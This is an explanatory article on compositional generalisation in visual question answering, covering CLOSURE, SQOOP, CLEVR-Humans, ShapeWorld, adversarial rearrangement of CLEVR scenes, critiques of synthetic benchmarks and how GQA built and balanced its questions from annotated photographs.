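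One suspected cause of failure on new combinations is the tensors that modules pass to one another. These stacks of feature maps can hold much more than the result of a step, and a later module can come to depend on details that are present only after certain earlier steps. Modules trained together in one arrangement may then fail in another.

To test this, they designed Vector-NMN, whose modules pass on much less information. Each module computes feature maps directly from the image and keeps only the largest value in each map. The next module uses these values to rescale its own maps, as FiLM does with the question. All modules share the same image filters and differ only in the rescaling.

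| Test, with true programs | Tensor-NMN | Its baseline | Vector-NMN | Its baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| embed_spa_mat | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| embed_mat_spa | 79.3% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| compare_mat | 90.7% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| compare_mat_spa | 91.2% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| and_mat_spa | 64.9% | 99.0% | 86.3% | 98.1% |
| or_mat | 44.8% | 94.4% | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| or_mat_spa | 47.9% | 93.1% | 88.6% | 89.9% |

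Vector-NMN roughly matched its baseline everywhere except on and_mat_spa. The two designs both scored about 98% on ordinary CLEVR questions, so CLEVR alone would have given no reason to prefer one.

Vector-NMN differs from Tensor-NMN in several ways, and Bahdanau and colleagues tried to find out which one mattered. Giving Tensor-NMN's modules direct access to the image was not enough, nor was sharing filters between modules while still passing on full feature maps. They concluded that reducing each module's output to a short vector is a key cause of the improvement, which fits their suspicion about the tensors.

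Better modules did not help with translating questions into programs. When Vector-NMN had to generate its own programs, its score on and_mat_spa dropped from 86.3% to 32.5%, almost the same as NS-VQA's.

### SQOOP, where modules generalised almost perfectly

A year earlier, some of the same researchers had judged module networks much more favourably. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) introduced a synthetic test called SQOOP (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs). Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows five letters or digits placed at random. Every question asks whether character X stands in one of four relations to character Y: left of, right of, above or below. With 36 characters, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions.

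The difficulty depends on which pairs of characters appear together in the training questions. In the hardest version, each X appears with only one Y, so the training set has 144 different questions, with around 7,000 images for each. The model is then tested on the other 4,896 questions. The images always contain distractors. If the question is whether A is left of B, the image shows A to the left of something else and something else to the left of B, so a model has to find both characters and compare their positions.

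In this version, FiLM got 34.7% of the questions wrong and MAC got 13.7% wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. MAC's error rate varied widely between runs, and in 3 of the 15 it was only about 0.5%. In those runs, one of MAC's steps had learned to focus on X and another on Y.

Module networks did almost perfectly or failed almost completely, depending on how their three modules were connected. In a tree, one module finds X in the image, another finds Y, and the last uses both results to check the relation. In a chain, the output of the X module goes into the Y module, whose output goes into the relation module. The tree solved even the hardest version of the task, while the chain did barely better than guessing, although it learned the task easily when the training set contained every pair of X and Y. Five chain networks trained the same way also gave answers to the test questions that were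 almost unrelated to one another.

The researchers had supplied the tree layout themselves. When a network had to learn which layout to use, it often kept to the one it had started near. One network that began with a 10% probability of using the tree ended up using the chain and got 47.5% of the questions wrong.

#### Why the two tests disagree

Essentially the same module design did very well on SQOOP but scored 44.8% on or_mat when given the true programs. In *CLOSURE*, Bahdanau and colleagues noted the conflict between these results and left its cause to future work.

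Program length cannot explain the conflict. A SQOOP question needs three modules and a CLOSURE question can need more than twenty, but Tensor-NMN scored 94.4% on the baseline questions for or_mat, whose programs are about as long as those of the or_mat questions themselves. Translation cannot explain it either, because both studies gave the networks the correct layout.

A more plausible explanation is that the two tests withhold different things from training. In SQOOP the arrangement of the modules never changes. The relation module always receives one result from the X position and one from the Y position, and it receives the result for every character during training, so only the pairing is new. In CLOSURE the arrangement changes, so an "or" module has to work on the result of a "same colour" step, as it never did in training. If feature maps carry traces of the steps that produced them,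 as the experiments with Vector-NMN suggest, a new arrangement should reduce accuracy more than a new pair of characters.

The variety of the training images matters too. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, repeated the SQOOP experiment with only the two characters being asked about in each training image, so that every character appeared with just one other. The tree networks' accuracy fell from almost 100% to 84% with one kind of module and 88.5% with the other. The original images had three more characters each, which exposed the networks to many combinations that were not in the questions.

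So the perfect score on SQOOP partly reflects how varied its pictures were. CLEVR's pictures are varied too, but it uses "same as" phrases in very few kinds of program. D'Amario and colleagues also found in a pilot experiment that a lack of variety in program layouts could harm generalisation, which is consistent with this being the cause of the failures on CLOSURE. Nobody has settled this by varying the pictures and the layouts separately on the same benchmark.

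### Repairing the gap

Bahdanau and colleagues then asked how many examples a model needs before it can handle the new combinations. They continued training the models on 36 questions from each test (252 in all), repeated 300 times and mixed with the original CLEVR questions.

When these examples came with their programs, NS-VQA reached 100% on all seven tests. Without the programs, it had to find them by sampling possible programs and favouring the ones that gave the right answer. It then scored at least 99.5% on six tests but only 51.2% on and_mat_spa. The translator gave the correct programs for that test such a low probability that it never sampled them, so training could not favour them.

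MAC, which doesn't use programs, improved on every test that had been difficult for it. Its score on and_mat_spa rose from 63.7% to 93.0%. On the two comparison tests it reached 80.7% and 83.3%, still more than 15 points below its baseline, with large differences between runs.

As with CoGenT, the extra training means these are no longer tests of new combinations, but they show that the systems were missing something small. A translator that goes from 69.5% to nearly 100% on or_mat after 36 examples already had the operations it needed but had not learned to combine them that way.

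Another remedy is to design the network so that it has to build up the meaning of a question from its phrases. Bogin and colleagues made a model that works out which objects in the image each phrase refers to, starting with single words and combining them into longer phrases. While it processes "same size as the cube", it has no access to the rest of the question, so it cannot learn that this phrase means something slightly different after "or". It learned from answers alone, without programs, and scored 96.1% on CLOSURE.

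When Bogin and colleagues relaxed this restriction by first letting each word's representation include information from the whole question, average accuracy on CLOSURE fell to 87.5%, while accuracy on CLEVR stayed at about 99%.

The design is less suited, though, to questions that don't spell out each reasoning step. After some extra training, the model correctly answered 76.2% of the questions that crowd workers had written about CLEVR images, while MAC answered 81.5%. Answering a question like "What is the most common shape?" requires grouping the objects by shape, counting each group and taking the largest, but none of these steps corresponds to a phrase in the question.

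Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, let every word and every part of the image influence every other. By default, they do not cope well with new combinations. In *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering* (Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues, 2022), a standard Transformer trained on CLEVR scored 97.4% on CLEVR and 57.4% on CLOSURE. MDETR, a stronger Transformer-based system, fell from 99.7% to 53.3%. Giving the standard Transformer the true program as a list of words raised its CLOSURE score only to 64.5%.

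They then built module networks in which each module is a small Transformer. With true programs and a tree layout, these scored 95.4% on CLOSURE. High accuracy required the same operation to always use the same module. With 12 modules that each handled a fixed group of operations, accuracy was about 93%, even when the groups were random. With 12 modules assigned by position in the program, so that the first module always did the first step whatever the operation, accuracy was 68.4%.

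Yamada and colleagues also replaced each system's image-processing component with one trained on photographs. This improved accuracy on CoGenT by 6 to 9 points, but most of the systems gained less than 2 points on CLOSURE. Training on photographs helped the models separate colour from shape but did little to help them with unfamiliar arrangements of words.

### Newer models

A search of research preprints found no CLOSURE scores for models from 2025 or 2026. The newest scores it found were those of Yamada and colleagues.

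Specialised systems trained on CLEVR have little left to gain: *NeSyCoCo* (2024) presents one that scores 99.7%. Vision-language models do well without training on the benchmark. In *NePTune*, Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2025) tested three small ones and measured 93.6% for Qwen2VL-7B, 90.3% for InternVL2.5-8B and 85.0% for Ovis1.6-9B. Their strengths differ from those of the 2016 systems. InternVL2.5 answered 98.6% of the questions about whether two objects share an attribute, on which every model in 2016 could only guess, but only 74.6% of the counting questions.

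Kamali and Kordjamshidi point out that popular benchmarks may have been in the models' training data, which would make such scores less reliable. Scores also depend on the test conditions. In *VLM-UQBench* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 78.0% on 127 CLEVR questions about attributes, with its answers cut off after 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Blurring the images turned right answers into wrong ones on 26% of the questions.

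General language models can now work out the reasoning that CLEVR requires. Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026), in *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, gave models an hour and an empty file to write logical rules from which a separate solver program could derive the answers. The rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 100% on CLEVR, and GPT-5's scored 98.7%. These rules work on written facts rather than pixels, so the result is not evidence that the models can interpret the images.

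A current vision-language model's score on CLOSURE would be hard to interpret, because the questions are new only in comparison with CLEVR's training questions. Training data drawn from a large part of the web contains many "same as" phrases after "or", so a high score would not show that the model had combined familiar parts in a new way, though a low score would still reveal a weakness.

Kamali and Kordjamshidi report something close to such a low score. They gave the same models a different task on CLEVR-style scenes, locating the object that a phrase describes. InternVL2.5 succeeded 27% of the time, Qwen2VL 21% and Ovis1.6 only 4%. Yet when the researchers drew a box around an object and asked InternVL2.5 a simple yes/no question about it, such as whether it was blue, the model scored about 95 out of 100. They then had a language model write a program for each phrase that put many such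 questions to InternVL2.5 and combined the answers, which raised its success on the locating task from 27% to 91%. Some of the original failure may come from difficulty in stating a position, but InternVL2.5 could evidently recognise the parts.

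## What can results on simple synthetic scenes not show?

Systems with nearly perfect CLEVR scores still failed on CLOSURE, which used CLEVR's own images and words. Most critics of CLEVR have a more basic objection, that its world is too small and tidy. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj describe its core limitation as synthetic images, template-written questions and "limited ecological validity", meaning that a model's score may be a poor guide to how it would perform outside the test.

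### A world small enough to memorise

Hudson and Manning argue that CLEVR has so few kinds of object and property that a model can memorise all their combinations. Its questions would then require less composition than they appear to, because no combination would be new to the model.

High accuracy on CLEVR may not show that a model can handle new combinations of objects, because small combinations recur in the training images. CLEVR has 96 kinds of object and 70,000 training images. If scenes of three to ten objects are equally common, the training images contain any given pair of kinds, such as a small red metal cube and a large blue rubber sphere, about 300 times. They contain any given trio about 20 times and any given set of four about once. In *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts*, Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2020) doubt that success on CLEVR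 by networks that compare objects pair by pair would carry over to real tasks, because a CLEVR object carries less than seven bits of relevant information (seven bits can distinguish 128 things). CLEVR also has only 28 possible answers, while GQA has 1,878.

A model cannot memorise whole scenes, though, because the objects can stand almost anywhere and many questions depend on their positions. Memorisation therefore casts more doubt on CLEVR results about colours and shapes than on those about positions. CoGenT, itself a synthetic test, showed that the doubt about colours and shapes was justified.

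### Questions that people would not ask

In 2017, Johnson and colleagues tested how well models trained on CLEVR's template questions could answer questions written by people. They showed crowd workers CLEVR images and some of CLEVR's questions, and asked for new questions that would be "hard for a smart robot to answer" and whose answers were among those CLEVR allows. Three workers then tried each question, and the researchers discarded it if most got it wrong. The dataset, CLEVR-Humans, has 17,817 training questions, 7,202 validation questions and 7,145 test questions.

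The images are CLEVR's own, so any drop in accuracy comes from the questions. The table combines the results of Johnson and colleagues with later ones that Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024) collected in *Generalizing Visual Question Answering from Synthetic to Human-Written Questions*. The last column gives accuracy after extra training on the human-written questions.

| System | CLEVR | CLEVR-Humans, no extra training | CLEVR-Humans, extra training |
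|---|---|---|---|
| Blind network | 47.0% | 27.5% | 36.5% |
| Stacked attention, improved | 73.2% | 50.4% | 57.6% |
| 2017 module network | 95.4% | 54.0% | 66.6% |
| FiLM | 97.7% | 56.6% | 75.9% |
| MDETR | 99.7% | 59.9% | 81.7% |

Even MDETR, which made almost no mistakes on CLEVR, gave wrong answers to four out of ten questions written by people. Some of those questions only reword CLEVR's, for example by calling a cube a "box". Extra training helped with these, and the module network's translator learned to send "box" to the module for cubes. Other questions use familiar words such as "left" and "right" in their everyday sense instead of CLEVR's.

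Many questions also require skills that CLEVR never tests. To answer "What color is the object with a unique shape?", a system has to find the shape that occurs only once, and the 2017 network had no module for that. *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that many of MAC's errors on CLEVR-Humans involved stability, reflections, relative distances or negative questions. *FiLM* reports that, after extra training, FiLM could handle reflections and superlatives but still struggled with hypothetical scenarios.

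Kim and colleagues separated problems with language from problems with images by having GPT-4, which could not see the image, question MDETR in CLEVR's template language. GPT-4 could ask up to 20 simple questions before answering the human-written question. This raised accuracy on the validation questions from 59.5% to 74.3% without any training on human-written questions. MDETR could therefore extract much of the necessary information from the images, but often failed to when people asked in their own words.

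Because CLEVR excludes ill-posed questions, MDETR had never encountered one about "the cube" in a scene with no cube or several. When GPT-4 asked such a question, MDETR gave a wrong answer, so Kim and colleagues had to add a check that first asked MDETR whether the object existed and how many there were. People regularly ask about things that aren't there, and results on CLEVR don't show how a model will respond when they do.

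The gap between template questions and human ones is much smaller for vision-language models, which learned language from a far wider range of text. Kamali and Kordjamshidi measured 86.0% on CLEVR-Humans for InternVL2.5-8B, 84.1% for Qwen2VL-7B and 80.0% for Ovis1.6-9B, 4 to 10 points below the same models' scores on CLEVR. None of the three was trained for the task. NeSyCoCo, a specialised system, scored 99.7% on CLEVR but 56.1% on CLEVR-Humans. Most of the gap in the earlier systems probably came from training them only on templates, so template questions can still be a fair test of a model that learned language from other text.

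CLEVR-Humans understates how much everyday questions differ from CLEVR's, because the people who wrote its questions had just read questions from CLEVR and could ask only those with answers in CLEVR's answer set. They could not, for example, ask what an object was for.

### Systems that work only on CLEVR

Researchers have since built several systems of the kind that Johnson and colleagues warned about, with explicit knowledge of CLEVR's world. *A Neuro-Symbolic ASP Pipeline for Visual Question Answering* (2022) describes one where an object detector lists the objects in the image and hand-written logical rules run the question's program on the list. The rules allow only a size, a colour, a material, a shape, a number, or yes or no as an answer. The system therefore could not identify a dog in a photograph, and could at most report some combination of cubes, spheres and cylinders.

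NS-VQA has the same restriction. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (2018) also reports tests on CLEVR-Humans, and describes these questions as more realistic in style but belonging to "the same logic domain". Such systems are also now quick to build, because language models can write a complete set of rules for CLEVR in an hour.

A system with hand-written rules for cubes will obviously not work on dogs, but a general-purpose network can also depend on some feature of CLEVR, and this is harder to notice. FiLM has no parts designed for CLEVR's operations. In *How clever is the FiLM model, and how clever can it be?*, Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake (2018) trained it from scratch on a different synthetic world, ShapeWorld, to see whether it would do as well. ShapeWorld generates pictures of flat coloured shapes on a black background, and the model has to decide whether a statement about the picture is true, so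 guessing gives 50% accuracy. They trained a separate copy of FiLM on 500,000 examples of each type of statement.

| Type of statement | Example | FiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is a red square. | 100.0% |
| Number | At least two shapes are green. | 99.6% |
| Quantity | More than half the pentagons are red. | 97.7% |
| Relation, only two shapes in the picture | A red cross is to the left of a yellow shape. | 85.1% |
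| Relation | A red cross is to the left of a yellow shape. | 50.6% |

FiLM learned nothing about relations from half a million examples, although it answers nearly all CLEVR questions correctly and many of them depend on relations. Kuhnle and colleagues suspected that CLEVR's easier questions help a network to learn the harder ones. When they trained FiLM first on the pictures with two shapes and then on the full relational statements, it reached about 95%. Mixing the two sets also worked, but not when the easy examples made up 45% or 60% of the mixture. FiLM's score on CLEVR therefore shows that it can learn relations from CLEVR's mixture of questions, but it may fail to learn them from a different mixture.

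### Clean scenes and tidy relations

CLEVR keeps objects apart and defines "left" and "behind" by geometry, which avoids difficulties common in photographs. A high score therefore does not show that a model would understand "behind the kettle" in a real kitchen. The survey *Understanding in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports the criticism that CLEVR requires demanding reasoning about language but only limited visual understanding, because its objects are so simple.

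Overlap between objects can greatly affect a model's accuracy. When Kuhnle and colleagues let ShapeWorld's shapes cover up to 25% of one another, FiLM still learned to judge whether a shape existed (99.7%), but it scored 55.2% on statements about numbers, barely better than guessing. Its score on these statements rose to about 73% when they limited the overlap to 5%, and to 99.6% when they allowed none. They suggest that the network had trouble recognising a shape against another colour instead of the usual black. The size of this effect may be specific to flat shapes, but a tester who had used only separated shapes would have concluded that FiLM could count.

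CLEVR does contain some overlap, because an object can pass the visibility check with only a small part in view. *DDRprog* (Suarez, Johnson and Li, 2018) found that partly hidden objects caused many of its system's errors, and that one question could be answered only by elimination. The MAC paper attributes that model's remaining mistakes on CLEVR to heavy occlusion and to counts that were wrong by one. A difference between 97% and 99% accuracy on CLEVR may therefore depend more on seeing small slivers of objects than on reasoning.

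### Failures that random scenes miss

A model that scores highly on CLEVR may still fail on other scenes of the same kind, because the test scenes are a random sample and may not include the rare arrangements that the model gets wrong.

Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022), in *Measuring CLEVRness*, looked for such arrangements with a second network, the adversary, which tries to make the tested model fail by moving objects. For each question, it works as follows:

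1. The adversary receives the scene graph and the question, and chooses one of 49 possible shifts for each object, seven along each axis.
2. A program runs the question on the altered scene graph and rejects the scene if the correct answer has changed. It also rejects scenes that break CLEVR's rules on spacing, boundaries and visibility.
3. Blender renders the new scene, and the tested model answers the same question again.
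4. The adversary earns 1 point if a right answer has become wrong, and 0.1 if a wrong answer has changed. It loses 0.1 if the answer stays the same and 0.8 if its scene was invalid.

The adversary learns only from the model's answers and needs no access to its internals. The boundary check was necessary because without it, the adversary spread the objects so far apart that the camera had to move back, which made large objects look small.

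Mouselinos and colleagues randomly divided CLEVR's questions into games of 10, 100 or 1,000 questions and trained a separate adversary for each game. They repeated each game 30 times from different random starting points. The table gives accuracy after the adversary's moves.

| System | CLEVR | Games of 10 | Games of 100 | Games of 1,000 | Worst game of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention | 72.1% | 61.8% | 66.1% | 70.2% | 80% → 28% |
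| FiLM | 96.2% | 83.9% | 89.1% | 93.8% | 100% → 48% |
| 2017 module network | 96.9% | 84.3% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 100% → 48% |
| MDETR | 99.7% | 93.7% | 96.1% | 98.5% | 100% → 60% |
| Transformer with perfect sight | 96.8% | 89.3% | 94.7% | 95.7% | 100% → 77% |

In the ten-question games, MDETR's average accuracy fell from 99.7% to 93.7% after the moves, and its accuracy in the worst game fell from 100% to 60%. In the 1,000-question games, its average accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, and its accuracy in the worst game fell from 99.5% to 94.5%.

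The 60% figure is the worst result from many very small games, so it is easy to overrate. The average was 93.7%, slightly above the 92.6% that people scored on ordinary CLEVR questions. The small effect in the large games does not prove robustness, because it may only reflect a weaker adversary. A single adversary has to learn moves that work for every question in its game, which is much harder with 1,000 questions than with ten.

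Mouselinos and colleagues took a game of ten questions in which the adversary had found failures, and had a program rearrange the objects at random, with up to 5,000 attempts per question. MDETR's accuracy did not fall at all, and no system lost more than about half a point. A larger random test set would therefore probably not have revealed these failures.

The moves did not make the scenes harder to see. A separate object detector found the same objects with the same attributes before and after the moves. In a small survey with 20 pairs of images, people recognised 91% of the cases where the answer had stayed the same and 95% of those where it had changed. The Transformer that received the true scene graph instead of an image provides stronger evidence, because it still lost 7.5 points in the games of ten and those errors cannot come from vision.

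Adding the adversary's scenes to a network's training data made the network only marginally more robust and slightly worse on ordinary CLEVR questions. To find out how much training a network would need to cope with every arrangement, Mouselinos and colleagues then built miniature worlds with two, three or four objects on a 7 by 7 grid. They trained networks on part of the possible arrangements and tested them on the rest. The networks needed more training examples as the number of objects and the variety of questions increased. Full CLEVR scenes have up to ten objects, so a random training set can cover only a tiny fraction of their arrangements.

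All of these experiments depended on a complete scene graph, which let a program recompute the right answer after the researchers moved a cube and confirm that it had not changed. This control makes CLEVR's world narrow, but it also let the researchers find failures that the ordinary test set had missed.

### What a failure shows and what a pass shows

Defenders of simple tests can answer many of these objections by arguing that a failure is strong evidence of a missing skill, since a model that cannot compare two cubes on a plain gray floor presumably cannot compare two cups on a crowded table either. Passing is weak evidence that the model has the skill, because it may have used a shortcut that works only in simple scenes.

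Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose a tester thinks a model is as likely to have a certain skill as to lack it. Models with the skill pass the test 95% of the time, and models without it pass 50% of the time by using shortcuts. After a failure, the probability that the model has the skill drops from 50% to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 9%.

After a pass, it rises only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50) ≈ 66%.

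The argument holds best for models trained on the synthetic images. The 2016 systems were trained on 70,000 CLEVR images, so unfamiliar images cannot explain why they could only guess whether two objects were the same size. A pass is weak evidence of general ability. MDETR, for example, was nearly perfect on CLEVR but did badly on both CLOSURE and CLEVR-Humans. A pass may not carry over even to another synthetic test, since essentially the same module design succeeded on SQOOP and failed on CLOSURE.

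Even for these models, a failure is stronger evidence about the trained model than about its design. Stacked attention learned to compare attributes much better after researchers changed its final stage, and FiLM learned ShapeWorld's relations after training on easier images. It would have been wrong to conclude from the first results that such networks could not learn relations.

The argument is much weaker for models pretrained on photographs, because a scene that is easy for a person may be unfamiliar to the model. Kuhnle and colleagues found by accident that FiLM scored only 65–70% on ShapeWorld statements such as "There is a red square" when it used its usual image component, which is pretrained on photographs. It scored 100% with an image component trained from scratch on the shapes. The statements were the same in both cases, so the failure came from how the system processed the images.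 Others had found that the two kinds of component did about equally well on CLEVR's more realistic renderings.

In the invented example, suppose that only 60% of models with the skill now pass, because the images or the answer format are unfamiliar to them, and that only 20% of models without it pass, because they have not learned CLEVR's shortcuts by training on it. After a failure, the probability that the model has the skill is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.80), or about 33%, instead of 9%. After a pass, it is 75% instead of 66%. So for a pretrained model, a failure is weaker evidence that the skill is missing than it was for the systems of 2016, and a pass can be somewhat stronger evidence that the skill is present. A pass loses that advantage if CLEVR's questions were in the pretraining data, which is possible for any public benchmark.

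Running the same test on real scenes can show whether unfamiliar images caused a failure. *CVT-Bench* (2026), which tests how models track positions when the viewpoint changes, combines 100 scenes from CLEVR's renderer with 100 real indoor scenes for this purpose.

### Should synthetic tasks become harder?

By 2018, several systems had beaten people on CLEVR. Suarez and colleagues, two of whom had helped to create CLEVR, argued for more complex synthetic tasks, perhaps with harder logical inference over general knowledge, rather than a return to photographs. They expected that designing a convincing test of visual understanding would take many rounds of trial and error, and each round is slow and expensive with photographs.

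CLOSURE, published the following year, supports this view, since it revealed differences between systems that did not show up on CLEVR. The adversary of Mouselinos and colleagues did the same without any new kind of object or question. Harder synthetic tasks can therefore address memorised combinations, shortcuts and unlucky gaps in the test set, but not the objections to clean scenes and simplified relations, because harder logic does not make the images more like photographs.

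Kuhnle and colleagues also defend synthetic data, and doubt that anyone could control real-world data to the same degree. But they think researchers should stop treating a dataset as a task to be solved. They would prefer many small tests, each aimed at one ability, and more effort spent on analysing existing models than on building a new model for each dataset. FiLM's results on ShapeWorld are a good argument for testing abilities separately, since its average over the five types of statement in the table would have been about 87%, hiding that it had learned nothing about relations.

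## How does GQA apply CLEVR's method to photographs?

Hudson and Manning applied CLEVR's method to photographs in GQA, whereas harder synthetic tasks still use clean images. In this method, a computer answers a question by running the question's program on a scene graph. People had to write the scene graphs for GQA's photographs, and much of the work of building GQA went into making these annotations reliable enough to run programs on.

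### Scene graphs written by people

GQA takes most of its graphs from Visual Genome, a collection of 108,249 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. *Visual Genome* (2016) describes how crowd workers labelled them. In early trials, workers who wrote scene graphs directly tended to record easy, common relations, such as a man wearing a shirt, and to neglect the important parts of the picture. The researchers therefore asked for short descriptions first. A worker drew a box around part of the image and wrote something like "woman in shorts is standing behind the man". Software rejected descriptions too similar to earlier ones, and workers continued until each image had 50 descriptions.

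Other workers then picked out the objects in each description (woman, shorts, man) and drew a tight box around each. They added the attributes and relations that the description mentioned: the woman is standing, is in shorts and is behind the man. The researchers joined these small graphs into one for the whole image. If two boxes overlapped almost completely, workers decided whether they showed the same object. Three workers voted on each item except the objects, which had a faster check, and an item stayed in if at least two judged it correct.

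More than 33,000 workers helped annotate Visual Genome, completing about 800,000 tasks in six months after 15 months of trials. Even so, its graphs contain only what somebody chose to mention. If nobody described the cup on a table in the background, a program that looks for cups will wrongly return "no".

### Cleaning the graphs

Visual Genome's workers used their own words, so the same figure could be a "man" in one description and a "person" in another. Hudson and Manning corrected typing errors, merged synonyms and dropped rare or vague terms. That left 2,690 classes: 1,740 kinds of object, 620 attributes and 330 relations. They arranged these in a hierarchy with 60 categories, such as animals and fruits, so a question can call a bear "the animal". They also removed relations that would sound odd in a question, such as "hand hugging bear".

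Software used the boxes to add relations that no worker had written, such as "to the left of" where the objects' positions made this clear. It also marked pairs of objects with the same colour, material or shape. Some images were labelled with a location or the weather if the objects made it obvious.

Missing objects were a harder problem. When a question depended on an object being absent, or being the only one of its kind, Hudson and Manning required confirmation from object detectors, networks that find and name the objects in a picture. They set the detectors to report even doubtful detections, so one doubtful detection of a second cup was enough to stop the generator from writing "the cup".

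Crowd workers wrote graphs for about 5,000 more photographs, which the researchers kept hidden for the test set. This brought the total to 113,018.

### From a photograph to a question

GQA's generator uses 524 question patterns in 117 groups, and each group has its own program. Hudson and Manning wrote 250 of the patterns by hand. They made the other 274 by replacing particular words with blanks in questions that people had written for VQA 1.0. For example, "What color is the apple?" became a pattern for asking about any attribute of any object.

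One of the photographs in the GQA paper shows a table with a tray on it. The questions and answers published with it imply a scene graph with at least these entries:

| Object | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| table | small, oval, wooden | |
| tray | light brown | on top of the table |
| cup | | on top of the tray, same colour as the napkin |
| napkin | | same colour as the cup |
| fruit | | to the left of the tray |

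To write a question, the generator goes through the graph and picks, for example, the tray and its colour. It then picks a suitable pattern at random, such as one that offers two alternatives. It still needs a phrase that identifies the tray and a wrong colour to set against the right one. With "the tray on top of the table" and "black", the question becomes "Is the tray on top of the table black or light brown?" Its program is, in outline:

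select table → relate "on top of" to tray → choose colour: black or light brown

A computer running this on the graph finds the table, follows the link to the tray and reads off "light brown".

The phrase for the tray could have been longer. Where the detectors confirm that there is only one tray, the generator can simply write "the tray". Otherwise it uses a description that involves another object, and that object may need a description of its own. Another question about the same photograph asks whether any fruit lies to the left of the tray that the cup stands on. Its program starts with the cup:

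select cup → relate "on top of" to tray → relate "to the left of" to fruit → exist

The program returns "yes". A CLEVR question family fixes the whole program except for its blanks, while a GQA pattern fixes only the outline. Nested descriptions like this one make the chain longer.

GQA's steps are no more complicated than CLEVR's. Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026), in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, used a set of logical rules for each benchmark to carry out its programs, with 60 rules for GQA and 72 for CLEVR. Given a correct graph and program, the GQA rules always derive the correct answer.

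The wrong colour in the tray question is a decoy. The generator also needs believable decoys for questions whose answer is "no". If a photograph shows a girl eating cake, "Is the girl eating ice cream?" is a reasonable test, but a model could answer "Is the girl eating a fence?" without looking at the photograph. The generator therefore chooses things that a girl is likely to eat and that fit the rest of the scene. It avoids decoys too close to the truth, such as pink for something orange, because people might disagree about the answer.

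GQA's question generator avoids questions that contain their own answer ("What color is the red apple?") and questions with several right answers ("What is on the table?"). Each question comes with a short answer and a full-sentence answer. In one sample record, the short answer to "Is there a red apple on the table?" is "no", and the full-sentence answer is that there is an apple but it is green.

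The result was 22,669,678 questions, about 200 for each photograph.

### Smoothing the answers

A model that never sees the photographs could still guess many of these answers. For example, it could guess that an apple is red, because most of the apples in the photographs are. CLEVR's generator avoids this problem partly by colouring objects at random. Hudson and Manning could not change the objects in their photographs, so they discarded questions to make the answers harder to guess.

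The programs allowed the questions to be grouped at two levels. A question's global group depends on the type of answer, such as all questions about colour, and its local group also depends on the subject, such as the colour of apples. Smoothing the answers only within global groups would not be enough. If a dataset had 100 questions about red tomatoes and 100 about green grass, "red" and "green" would be equally common overall, but a model could still guess the answer from the word "tomato".

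Within each group, the procedure ranks the answers from most to least common. At each position in this ranking, it compares the answers so far (the head) with the remaining ones (the tail), and discards questions from the head until it is no more than a fixed number of times as large as the tail. It also limits the ratio between the frequencies of each answer and the next, which keeps the answers in the same order.

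Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has 1,000 questions about the colour of apples, and the head may be at most four times as large as the tail.

| Answer | Before | After | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 800 | 140 | 80% | 56% |
| green | 150 | 60 | 15% | 24% |
| yellow | 50 | 50 | 5% | 20% |

At the top of the list, the head is "red" alone. It has 800 questions, exactly four times the tail's 200, so nothing changes. One place further down, the head is "red" and "green" with 950 questions, and the tail has 50. The head therefore has to shrink to 200, four times the tail. Cutting both answers in proportion would leave 168 red and 32 green, making green rarer than yellow. If the rule on neighbouring answers allows yellow to be at most five-sixths as common as green, 60 green questions must stay, which leaves 140 red.

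A model that always answers "red" would score 80% before smoothing and 56% after. Smoothing discards three-quarters of the questions, which is acceptable for a generator that can write 200 questions per photograph but would be very wasteful if people had written them.

Hudson and Manning measured the effect using entropy, which is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all answers are equally common. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the answers, where *p* is each answer's share. In the example, entropy rises from 0.88 to 1.43, an increase of 61%. Across GQA, they report an increase of 72%.

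GQA deliberately keeps "red" as the most common answer for apples, to preserve the tendencies of the real world. The paper argues, as it does in objecting to VQA-CP, that sensible guesses should earn some credit. A model that knows about apples still has an advantage when the picture is unclear, but guessing earns it much less than before.

This leaves some bias in the balanced set. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, found enough local groups with uneven answers to build a separate test from the questions with rarer answers. Discarding questions also cannot add an answer that no photograph supports. If every banana in the collection is yellow, all questions about the colour of bananas have the same answer, however many are discarded.

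After smoothing, Hudson and Manning adjusted the mixture of question types and removed near-duplicate questions, leaving 1.7 million, about 7.5% of the original set. By their count, 52% of GQA's questions are compositional, compared with 3% in VQA 2.0. They then split the photographs into 70% for training and 10% each for validation, testing and a public challenge, keeping all questions about a photograph in the same split.

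### The results in 2019

Hudson and Manning tested several networks on GQA, including bottom-up attention, which had won the 2017 VQA challenge. The strongest was MAC, which they had designed for CLEVR. To measure human accuracy, they gave 4,000 random questions to crowd workers and took the majority of five answers to each.

| System | All questions | Open | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the local group | 31.31% | 16.99% | 47.53% |
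| Blind network | 41.07% | 22.69% | 61.90% |
| Simple network with image and question | 46.55% | 31.80% | 63.26% |
| Bottom-up attention | 49.74% | 34.83% | 66.64% |
| MAC | 54.06% | 38.91% | 71.23% |
| People | 89.3% | 87.4% | 91.2% |

(The paper's abstract gives 42.1% for the blind network, but its results table gives 41.07%.)

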